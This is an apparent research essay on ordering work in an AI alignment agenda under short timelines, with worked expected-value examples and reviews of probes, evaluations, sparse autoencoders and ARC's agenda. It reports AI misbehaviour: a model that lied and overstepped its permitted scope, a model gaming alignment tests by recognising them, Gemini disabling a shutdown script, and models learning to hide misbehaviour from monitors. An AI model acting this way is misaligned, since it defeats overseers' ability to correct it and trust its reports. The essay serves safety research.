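No team knows its deadline, so suppose it is 10, 14, 20 or 36 months away and the team finds out only when the deadline arrives. Finishing B alone is worth 0.1. The fallback again takes 12 months and is worth 0.3, and finishing both is worth 0.4. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

A team that starts with R learns at month six whether R works. If it does, the team builds B and completes the agenda at month 12, in time for every deadline except the 10-month one. If R fails, the team can start on the fallback immediately and have it ready at month 18, or build B first, by month 12, and have the fallback ready only at month 24.

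A team that starts with B finishes B at month six and learns whether R works at month 12. If R fails, the fallback is ready at month 24.

With a 20-month deadline, for instance, starting with R and keeping the fallback in reserve is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58. Starting with B is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.46. The same steps give the expected value for each deadline:

| Deadline | R first, then the fallback if R fails | R first, then B if R fails | B first |
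|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 14 months | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 20 months | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 36 months | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team must weight each row by the probability it assigns to that deadline. A moderate forecast might give the four deadlines, in order, chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. Under that forecast, starting with R and then turning to the fallback is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.498. A forecast of shorter timelines might instead give chances of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%.

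| Forecast | R first, then the fallback if R fails | R first, then B if R fails | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.498 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Short | 0.282 | 0.294 | 0.334 |

The team should start with R under the moderate forecast and with B under the short one. Starting with the fallback is worse than either, at 0.388 and 0.224 respectively. If the team starts with R and R fails, it should go to the fallback under the moderate forecast, but build B under the short one, because it probably won't have time for the fallback.

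### What drives the reversal?

With the short forecast, the better of the two plans that start with R does as well as starting with B at every deadline except 10 months, where it gets 0 and starting with B gets 0.1. The 10-month deadline has a 40% chance, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.04. So B comes first only because time may run out after a single part.

With the moderate forecast, the 20-month deadline matters most. R fails half the time, and learning this early leaves enough time for the fallback, which is worth an extra 0.12. This gain outweighs what the team loses if the deadline is 10 or 14 months.

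Whether B should come first also depends on its stand-alone value, which must be more than about 0.17 with the moderate forecast but only more than about 0.026 with the short one. The assumption that B and the fallback add up to 0.4 doesn't affect the order, because the team can finish both only with a 36-month deadline, and then it finishes both in either order.

Better forecasting helps less than one might expect. If the team learned its exact deadline at month six, when it also learns whether R works, starting with R would be worth 0.306 under the short forecast, still less than 0.334. By then the team has spent the only six months in which it could have finished B before a 10-month deadline.

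The team may also be able to divide B. Suppose the first two months of work produce a basic monitor worth 0.06, and four more months add the remaining 0.04. If the team builds the basic monitor, then tries R, and then makes its best next move, it scores 0.529 with the moderate forecast and 0.324 with the short one. This beats both original orders under the moderate forecast and nearly matches the better one under the short forecast. The schedule has no slack with a 20-month deadline, because if R fails, it now fails at month eight and leaves exactly 12 months for the fallback. Still, a team that can't decide which forecast to believe should look for a small piece of B that it can deploy quickly before choosing which whole part to do first.

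### Which parts are useful without the rest?

A practical test is whether a developer would do anything differently if it had this part and nothing else from the agenda.

Evaluations can pass this test. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope it had permission for and whether it reported what it had done. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI didn't need a complete solution to alignment for these evaluations to change its decision.

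Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, are another example. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes performed about as well as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases the probe was least sure about.

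Those probes are meant to detect malicious users, while the example team worries about dishonest models. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what B could run. The researchers trained them on 163,016 conversations to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task, asking the agent after every action whether it had done anything the user had not requested.

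The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of these tasks, and the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions reached 97.7%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 50%. The difference is small, but the probes also worked where reading the text can't help. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one was lying. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

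This makes it quite plausible that B has positive value on its own, but it doesn't settle R, which has to work on models that have learned to disguise what they believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that their training data is largely artificial and that few of the conversations include any reasoning by the model.

The value of a training fix is harder to estimate. Companies readily adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback because it makes models more useful as well as less offensive. But a fix aimed at deception may only appear to work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out in *What's the short timeline plan?* that punishing a model whenever it schemes (secretly works against its developers) may make it scheme less, or may just make it better at hiding it. Until someone can tell these effects apart, any estimate of such a fix's stand-alone value is close to a guess.

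Parts at the other end are mainly useful for completing a proof or a guarantee. For instance, researchers have shown that honest strategies succeed in some forms of AI debate under idealised assumptions. The theorem might be essential to an agenda based on debate, but it protects nobody until a developer trains a capable system using debate. When Dung and Mai (2025) wrote *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they knew of no state-of-the-art language model whose training included debate.

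A part's stand-alone value can change, because a team can often find another use for it. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, is an example. It set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. This plan needed mathematical tools, AI systems able to use them, convincing applications and, eventually, international consensus.

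ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed course in November 2025 because AI was improving faster than its staff had expected. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), the programme cancelled the part meant to develop specialised AI systems, since staff now expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the same abilities soon. It widened its work on tools and turned towards cybersecurity, with a mathematically verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Programme director David Dalrymple explained that with shorter timelines "we need to make an impact sooner" and that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

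In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme moved £18 million to the tools. She also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would aim to make society more resilient instead. This gave the tools a purpose that no longer depended on every other part of the original plan, since a verified firewall is useful even if no one builds the gatekeeper.

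ARIA's choice doesn't show that routine work should come first in general. ARIA dropped a part that it expected other people to deliver anyway, which is a good reason to drop a part under any timeline. The new version also keeps some long-term theoretical work. Nobody yet knows whether the verified systems will reduce the risk from advanced AI by much.

### Safeguards that fail together

B's stand-alone value depends on which safeguards a developer already has. Suppose existing safeguards miss 20% of a model's sabotage attempts, and B's probes would also miss 20%. If the misses are independent, only 4% of attempts get past both, so B prevents another 16%. But if the probes miss 80% of the attempts that the existing safeguards miss, 16% get past both, so B prevents only another 4% and has a quarter of the value.

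If B was worth 0.1 with independent misses, it is now worth 0.025, even though the probes are no less accurate than before. This value is just below the 0.026 B needs to come first under the short forecast, so there is no longer a reason to start with B.

Dung and Mai examined how much of this overlap to expect among alignment techniques. In their example, 10 safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All 10 fail together in only one in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if the failures are perfectly correlated, which means nine of the safeguards add no protection.

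They then checked seven techniques against seven general conditions that might defeat them, such as models that pretend to be aligned from early in training, AI systems that collude with each other, and sudden jumps in ability. They judged reinforcement learning from human feedback to be vulnerable to five of these. They judged two closely related techniques to be vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. These were reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.

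These three techniques are also among the easiest to add to current models. In the analysis, the techniques with the fewest weaknesses were Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve. Both would require expensive changes to how companies now build AI. The parts that a team with a short deadline can deploy in time are therefore likely to share weaknesses with what developers already use.

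Representation engineering finds the internal activations associated with a concept such as honesty and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Dung and Mai think it needs few resources and is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions. Debate is not vulnerable to one of those two, early deception, so they recommend research on combining the two methods. Both are vulnerable to the other condition, which is that a model may behave well in training but generalise dangerously afterwards.

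Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their entries are informed judgements, not measurements of how often techniques fail together, and two techniques can share a weakness without failing on the same occasions. They also left out monitoring and evaluations, which they think are promising because they differ so much from the techniques in the study. Even so, a team should ask what its part would catch that existing safeguards miss, which it can't tell from a high accuracy score.

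B's value may also depend on whether R is possible, since models that disguise their beliefs well enough to defeat R would probably also fool B's simpler detectors. In the extreme case, B alone is worth 0.1 if R is possible and nothing if it isn't. With the short forecast, starting with R is then worth 0.276 and starting with B is worth 0.274. The order reverses only if the part that comes first remains useful when the hardest part fails.

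### How planners allow for short timelines

Google DeepMind has adopted a general version of the argument for deployable parts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that some approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, while rougher ones would be ready sooner. They are very uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, whose safeguards a developer could put in place quickly if necessary, and focus on methods that fit easily into how companies already train models.

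Hobbhahn's plan goes further in this direction. He wrote it in January 2025 for an imagined developer that expects AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. His two minimum goals are that the developer keeps its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure from theft, and that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully.

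Hobbhahn divides the work into two layers by priority. The first consists largely of things a developer could start on at once:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to how they actually reach decisions
- monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions
- control measures, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is scheming
- research on when and why models scheme
- evaluations
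- physical and computer security

The second layer includes interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and research on supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Hobbhahn wants this research to continue, but he thinks that with so little time, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". The plan leaves the alignment of more capable systems mostly to later research, much of it done by AI.

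Hobbhahn first wrote that a plan without everything in the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe, which would mean that his own plan would work only if every part of that layer was in place. A commenter disagreed, arguing that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully, even without other control measures. Hobbhahn accepted the criticism and made a weaker claim, that leaving something out would push the risk above what he thinks humanity should accept. On that reading, each measure has some value on its own, and a developer that manages only half the list is still better off than one that manages none of it.

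That value still depends partly on keeping the model weights secure. Hobbhahn warns that if someone steals them, most other alignment work loses much of its effect, because nobody can make the thief apply that work. A monitor built on B would cover only the copies the developer runs.

Both plans prepare for a short deadline because one is possible, but a team also has to decide how much weight to give that possibility. Forethought argues that the weight depends on both the scenario's probability and its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if the scenario came about. For work on preventing AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

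Its two authors each estimated the second factor, the value of a future without takeover. One put it 1.29 times as high, and the other 1.54 times as high, if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, largely because they think a very early transition is more likely to leave power in a few hands. By these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

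Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that standard. Funders probably don't, because talent would be scarcer than money. Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if AGI is two to 10 years away, and that direct work best suits the shorter end of this range and funding the longer end.

The authors call this a rough research note and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed their ranking. In the R and B example, though, a correction of this size would not change the decision. With the short forecast, the team should start with R only if the 20-month deadline counts more than five times as heavily as the 10- and 14-month deadlines.

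Forethought also advises people to consider how likely others are to solve the problems their own progress depends on. When time is short, this favours parts that are useful on their own. R helps only if someone also builds B and a developer adopts the result before the deadline, while B needs only to be adopted in time. Both building B and getting a developer to adopt the result become less likely as the deadline gets closer.

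### False confidence and the unsolved problem

A part that works badly can be worse than nothing if people trust it. Suppose B is worth 0.1 when developers understand its limits, but does 0.2 of harm when a clean result persuades them to release a model they would otherwise have held back. If the chance of that harm is one in four, B's expected stand-alone value is 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.025. This is again slightly too little for B to come first under the short forecast.

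High test scores don't rule this out. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier findings that a probe can have an AUROC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content, and that a system can do its task worse when it acts on warnings from a critic with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe may have learned another feature that happened to occur with malicious content in the test. For example, probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did not carry over to long ones. Their methods also did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

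Developers can also create false confidence by training a model against its own monitor. Shah and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The monitor would raise fewer alarms, and developers might mistake this for progress.

Other critics accept that the deployable parts work but think they don't address the problem that matters most. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* noted that it says little about how to align a model in the first place. The commenter wrote that control works until it fails, and that evaluations help only if developers stop deploying capable models that scheme. Competition might push a company or a government to keep deploying them even when the evidence of scheming is clear.

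OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model because of its evaluations. But those evaluations did not show OpenAI how to make the next model honest. An evaluation's usefulness therefore depends on how long developers are willing to wait and whether anyone uses that time to work on R.

This criticism is strongest when the team has time to finish the agenda, because choosing B then means passing up a real chance of solving the problem. It is much weaker when the deadline is 10 months away, because a team that spends those months on R may learn whether the method works but will not have the software to use it on the models that matter.

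## Can researchers find out early whether the hardest part is feasible?

A team that spends six months on R may not learn whether the method can work, because attempts at hard alignment problems rarely give a clear answer. The calculations so far assumed that the team would find out.

An attempt tests only one version of an approach. Suppose a method for R has three steps, with 10 reasonable ways to do each. That makes 1,000 versions, and if the choices have to fit together, a failed experiment rules out only one. If the team could check each step separately, it would need only 30 checks, but the steps usually interact. For example, a poor set of training questions can make every way of reading the activations look useless.

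Researchers also rarely prove that something is impossible. The CAP theorem can rule out the childcare company's calendar because it precisely defines what the system would have to do. Nobody has defined a model's beliefs that precisely, and a theorem about one definition wouldn't settle the question for the others. People usually abandon an approach because they judge it unpromising, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did with its own research.

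Finally, the models that the team wants to certify don't exist yet. Dingeto instructed the models in his experiment to conceal answers, but a future model might conceal things without being told to, and more skillfully. A method that works today may therefore fail later. An early failure can also be misleading, because a weak model may have no stable belief for the method to find.

### How much does one failure tell the team?

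Let the 60% now be the chance that R is impossible, and suppose that a six-month attempt fails half the time even if R is possible. If the attempt fails, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that R is impossible:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Six months of work have moved the estimate only from 60% to 75%. If the attempts are independent, each further failure doubles the odds against R again.

| Failed attempts | Months spent | Chance that R is impossible |
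|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 12 | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 92% |

Going by the table, the team would need 18 months to become more than 90% sure. It would probably need longer, because attempts by the same people tend to share flaws, so a second failure adds less evidence than the table implies.

After the first failure, the team has to decide whether to switch to its fallback. The fallback again takes 12 months and is worth 0.3, while completing the agenda is worth 1. There is still a 25% chance that R is possible, so a second attempt has a 12.5% chance of success.

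With a 20-month deadline, the team has 14 months left. That is enough time to do the fallback, or to try R again and build B if R works, but not to try R again and then do the fallback. Switching to the fallback is worth 0.3 and trying R again is worth 0.125, so the team should switch. With a 24-month deadline, the team has 18 months left, and a second failure would still leave 12 months for the fallback. Trying R again is then worth 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.3, or about 0.39, so the team should try again.

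The evidence about R is the same in both cases. With the 20-month deadline, the team should switch even if it ignores that evidence. At the original estimate of 60%, a second attempt would have a 20% chance of success, which is worth less than the fallback. A team can therefore have good reason to stop working on R long before showing that R is impossible.

### How can a team learn more per month?

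The team learns a lot from a failure only if that failure would be unlikely if R were possible. Failure of the six-month attempt is weak evidence against R, because the attempt often fails whether or not R is possible. Some tests that take much less work give better evidence.

One early test is to measure an upper bound on performance by supplying answers that nobody would have when certifying a real model. The team could take a model that researchers have trained to hide a known fact, and train a classifier on its activations with the correct answers as labels. If the classifier can't detect the fact even with this help, a method that has to work without the answers is unlikely to succeed.

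Suppose this test takes two weeks, and that the classifier fails 5% of the time if R is possible and 60% of the time if it isn't. A failure then raises the chance that R is impossible from 60% to 95%, a larger increase than three failed six-month attempts would produce. A pass lowers it only to 39%, since the classifier may have passed by learning some quirk of the artificial model.

A team can also use crude stand-ins for the parts it isn't worried about. It can run a slow script on one mid-sized model in place of B and start testing R in the first week. Using a stand-in for R to get a prototype of B running would be much less useful, because the team already expects B to work.

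In theoretical work, one counterexample can rule out many versions of an approach at once. Suppose an argument that Dingeto's readout is reliable does not depend on whether the model has learned to disguise what it recognises. The argument would then also apply to a model trained to disguise it, and Dingeto says such a model can defeat the method. Any argument of this kind must therefore be wrong, whatever its other details.

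A failed experiment can rule out a whole group of methods if the team works out why it failed. Suppose the team tried to read some information from a network's activations. If they read the wrong layer, the failure is almost no evidence against other versions, but if the activations don't contain the information, every method that reads them will fail. A team that doesn't look for the cause can spend months on variants that all fail for a reason it could have found in the first few weeks.

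Losing enthusiasm for an approach doesn't rule it out. A team that feels pessimistic should try to show that the approach can't work, and if the team can't show this, it should become somewhat more optimistic.

### What did DeepMind learn from sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how one team made this kind of decision without a clear verdict on feasibility. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for making AGI go well and measures its progress on what it calls proxy tasks, which it can test on current models and which stand in for problems with future models that nobody can study yet.

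Much of the earlier work concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A network's activations are long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. An SAE is a separate, simple network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one concept a person could recognise. If this worked for any activation, many other interpretability problems would become much easier, so SAEs were something like the R of this agenda.

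Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* drew wide attention to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) writes that in the first half of 2024, the team he leads learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped. He recalls trying to improve mediocre metrics without knowing whether this helped.

The team had shown that nothing broke when it applied SAEs to frontier models, and it had designed versions that reproduced activations more accurately with the same number of dictionary entries. Perfect accuracy wasn't realistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Accuracy could have improved just as much if SAEs were never going to be useful, and by Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely either way doesn't change the estimate of whether they would be.

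The team learned far more by testing SAEs on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. But they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as models' internal representations of whether they have stored facts about a particular person or thing.

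Nanda concludes that SAEs are useful when researchers have no idea what is going on inside a model, but that simpler tools work better when they already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team therefore gave SAEs a lower priority, as it had announced in an earlier progress report listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The team doubts that it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without the task-based tests.

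These tests measured whether SAEs are useful now, not whether full reverse-engineering is possible. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that the ambitious goal would work with more time and investment. It also reports that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in their error, so the error contains real structure. These results are evidence against one version of the approach, and a better version might capture more of that structure.

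Critics of the new approach point out that working with a model's internals takes more effort than writing a prompt. They worry that if every project has to beat a prompt on some task, researchers may drop work that improves understanding but has no immediate use. Researchers would then never find out whether full understanding was feasible.

A commenter who had left interpretability out of the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* said the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable. That may be right, but other researchers had guessed the opposite, and only tests could show who was correct.

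The evidence is less encouraging for R than for B. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that flaws in the best interpretability tools prevent very confident conclusions even if models can't disguise their thoughts. He still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards. Certification needs a confident conclusion, while a monitor built on B can be useful without one.

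### A result that didn't need full understanding

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

A small group led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two prompts, one implying a test and the other a real user. They then subtracted the difference, a direction associated with being tested, from the model's activations. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

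The group did this without understanding most of what was happening inside the model. SAEs did not beat the simple method, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that they would help with a task like this. The comparison was informative because either method could have done better, but the team described its expectation only after seeing the result.

The 8% figure may be flawed, because the direction the group subtracted might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

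Sometimes a quick test shows that a team doesn't need advanced methods. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Examining the model's internals would have taken a lot of work, so they began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

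### Was it the short timelines?

Short timelines are only part of the reason for DeepMind's change of direction. The team is uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but thinks two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that produces useful results by then. It was also disappointed by progress on ambitious interpretability, both its own and other people's. And it thinks research with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, even if AGI is 20 years away.

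The last two reasons could have led to a similar decision under long timelines. Newer models had also made better tests possible, because they showed behaviour worth studying, such as awareness of being tested. DeepMind's decision is therefore weak evidence that short timelines alone should lead researchers to set aside the hardest part.

The team prefers quick feedback. In exploratory work, it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and to drop it if it doesn't. Researchers who reach their time limit without a way to validate their ideas may extend it once.

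Two weeks of work can help show whether R is possible, because signs of life can appear much sooner than a solution. Suppose they appear within two weeks 80% of the time if R is possible and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the team sees none, the chance that R is impossible rises from 60% to 86%, as it would after two failed six-month attempts. Failing to solve R in two weeks would be much weaker evidence. Assuming a 5% chance of solving a possible R in that time, failure would raise the 60% estimate to only 61%.

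The limit also applies to each approach separately, so Google DeepMind lets researchers spend the next two weeks on another approach to the same hard problem. Some research, such as designing new network architectures, gives slower feedback and needs a longer limit.

### Should the team wait for better models?

When current models allow only very limited tests, the team usually advises waiting until models improve. For example, the team thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in a future model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. But the team is too unsure what such models will look like to study the problem productively.

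It even says that it would be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until researchers find better examples of naturally arising deception. For the team in the example, that would mean postponing R. Research on evaluation awareness also had to wait for examples, because people had discussed the idea for years but saw almost none before 2025.

Waiting doesn't have to lower a plan's value much if the team has other useful work. Suppose new models will arrive in six months, and six months of work on them will show clearly whether R is possible. With a 20-month deadline, the team can do the first half of its fallback while it waits. If R fails at month 12, it finishes the fallback at month 18, and if R succeeds, it finishes B at month 18. This plan is worth 0.58, the same as starting a clear test of R today. With a 14-month deadline, the team should build B while it waits. If B alone is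 worth 0.1, this plan is worth 0.46, which is also the same as starting with R.

The plan fails if the new models arrive too late for researchers to use a positive result. This is a serious problem for alignment because the arrival of more capable models also sets the deadline, so the best tests may become possible only when there is almost no time left.

Researchers can avoid some of the wait by giving a current model a property they expect future models to have. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post gave the example of writing the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. This can reveal secrets today, but more capable models may learn to watch for the trick. Researchers could tell a current model about the trick and see whether it still works.

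One DeepMind author agreed that artificial models can test a narrow question like this, but preferred to study real behaviour in real models where it exists. He doubted that open-ended exploration of an artificial model would teach researchers much about future systems. For R, an artificial test could show whether a particular disguise defeats the method, but not whether future models will use that disguise.

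### Does this way of choosing problems prevent breakthroughs?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised the reasoning behind DeepMind's approach in the comments on its post. He thinks people who focus on impact, comparative advantage and results within 10 years are less likely to make important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

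Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can succeed should generally favour it. He thought methods such as control measures and monitoring models' reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, although people might not be able to know in advance that they had solved the problem.

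Ngo wants more work that provides this advance knowledge. He later explained that he mainly objected to parts of the field other than interpretability, and that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep understanding of intelligence. But he doubts that work without a principled basis can be relied on to help. Their disagreement matters for the example because certifying a model requires knowing in advance that the method works, whereas a monitor can reduce risk without that assurance.

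Others in the thread took positions in between. One thought that looking for principled approaches often produces more ideas than looking for the easiest adequate fix, and that safety research used to emphasize principle too much but may now have overcorrected. Another pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger.

Ngo's examples are scientists whose curiosity paid off, so they don't show how often it does. Darwin had no deadline, and published his theory about two decades after thinking of it. But the Sonnet result gives Ngo some support, because Lindsey's group began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, rather than with a task to optimise. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. In another project he supervised, researchers explored for a month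 or two without a clear goal before they found something interesting.

Google DeepMind attributes the group's success partly to good research taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. The team accepts that undirected work might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team thinks the field already has too much undirected work, because many researchers enjoy it most.

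If breakthroughs are unpredictable, the team has less reason to start with R. A failed attempt is then little guide to whether the next idea will work, so the team doesn't learn much about whether R is feasible by starting early. It would be working on R mainly for the chance of success, and with a known deadline that chance is the same whether R or B comes first.

### How ARC made its hardest part easier to test

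Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept its ambitious goal and tried to make failure easier to recognise. ARC wants to find explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. A computer would search for each explanation while the network trains and express it in a mathematical language that people couldn't follow. Other programs would use the explanation to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, or to detect when a model produces a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason.

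David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and examined this agenda part by part after he left. ARC supported the project even though he had become very sceptical. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) covers how to find the explanations, and his next post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, covers one of their uses.

One of his doubts concerns ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. He mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. ARC couldn't find any simple argument for it, so its belief implies that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

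Matolcsi worried most about brute facts, which a model simply learns from its data. If a model follows "Barack" with "Obama", nothing inside the network explains the fact any further. But ARC can't treat "the model behaves well when asked" as another brute fact, because the good behaviour might hide deception. Matolcsi saw no workable way to separate brute facts from those that need an explanation.

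He also noticed that ARC often put off its hardest questions until it could deal with this problem, which it was avoiding because it had no good approach. Meanwhile, researchers practised on small networks with purely algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. These tasks made explanation easier to study but left out the problem he thought most likely to make the agenda fail.

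Matolcsi gave the ambitious version about a 0% chance of success, while he understood that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. He admits that his estimate may sound overconfident, and says that with such high stakes, he would have been obliged to keep working there if he had thought the chance was any higher. Most of his objections are that the plan is extremely ambitious and far from complete, which is weaker evidence against the plan than a reason why some part can't work.

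His careful review still affected the plan, without any new experiment. An ARC researcher first replied that the problem of learned facts would be easier to tackle once ARC had explanations. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, and that ARC should work to some extent on learned facts and explanations in parallel.

ARC has since changed the agenda, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate how often a network produces some output is to run it many times and count. ARC wants to get a better estimate by analysing how the network works. Unlike the early SAE scores, this goal has a clear standard for success, since an analysis that does worse than counting has failed.

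According to ARC, by 2026 Matolcsi's posts no longer covered much of what was central to its research. One important change, explained in a 2026 reply to Matolcsi from inside ARC, is that ARC now thinks it should be able to explain everything a network does in a purely computational setting, such as a chess game between two programs. It expects brute facts only when the network deals with data from the outside world, so they wouldn't excuse a failure to explain what a network does in chess.

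The reply says that this makes the agenda look more ambitious but moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC can therefore set aside the problem of real-world data until it knows whether it can explain the simpler cases. By doing this, ARC starts with what it now sees as the hardest part, though Matolcsi might still think the hardest part comes later.

The results so far are modest. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about joint work by current and former ARC researchers, describes tests of methods for estimating the probability of very rare model outputs. Methods that used the model's internals beat simple counting but did worse than the best methods that didn't use them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He also says that ARC is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as the training process it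 is meant to explain.

Christiano describes the agenda as two main bets. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the agenda is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. But he also forecasts a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, so ARC might not find out in time, even though its agenda is unusually testable.

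## Is it worth starting a hard part that people cannot finish before the deadline?

The reason given so far for starting with R is that an early failure frees time for something else. R may also deserve an early start because it takes longer than anything else in the agenda, or because AI systems could later finish what people began. These two reasons hold even if R turns out to be possible. The prospect of AI help might even justify starting R when people cannot finish it themselves before the deadline.

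### Which part must start first when teams work in parallel?

A single team does one part at a time, so the order doesn't affect when it completes a successful agenda, but with two teams the order can matter. Suppose R is now a chain of three six-month experiments. Each depends on the result of the one before, so a second team can't shorten the chain. B is programming that would take one team 12 months, but two teams can divide the work and finish in six.

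If one team starts R immediately while the other builds B, they finish at month 18. If both teams build B first, R starts at month 6 and they finish at month 24. With a deadline 20 months away, the agenda can succeed only if someone starts R soon. R is on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, so a month's delay to R delays the whole agenda by a month. B can start up to six months late without delaying the agenda.

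Delaying B also reduces the expected work on B, because R may fail in the meantime. Suppose R still has a 60% chance of failing, and the failure becomes clear after the first experiment in 30% of all cases, after the second in 20% and after the third in 10%. Work on B stops as soon as R fails.

| Plan | Expected work on B, in team-months | Finishing date if R succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams build B, then one starts R | 12 | Month 24 |
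| R and B start together | 10.2 | Month 18 |
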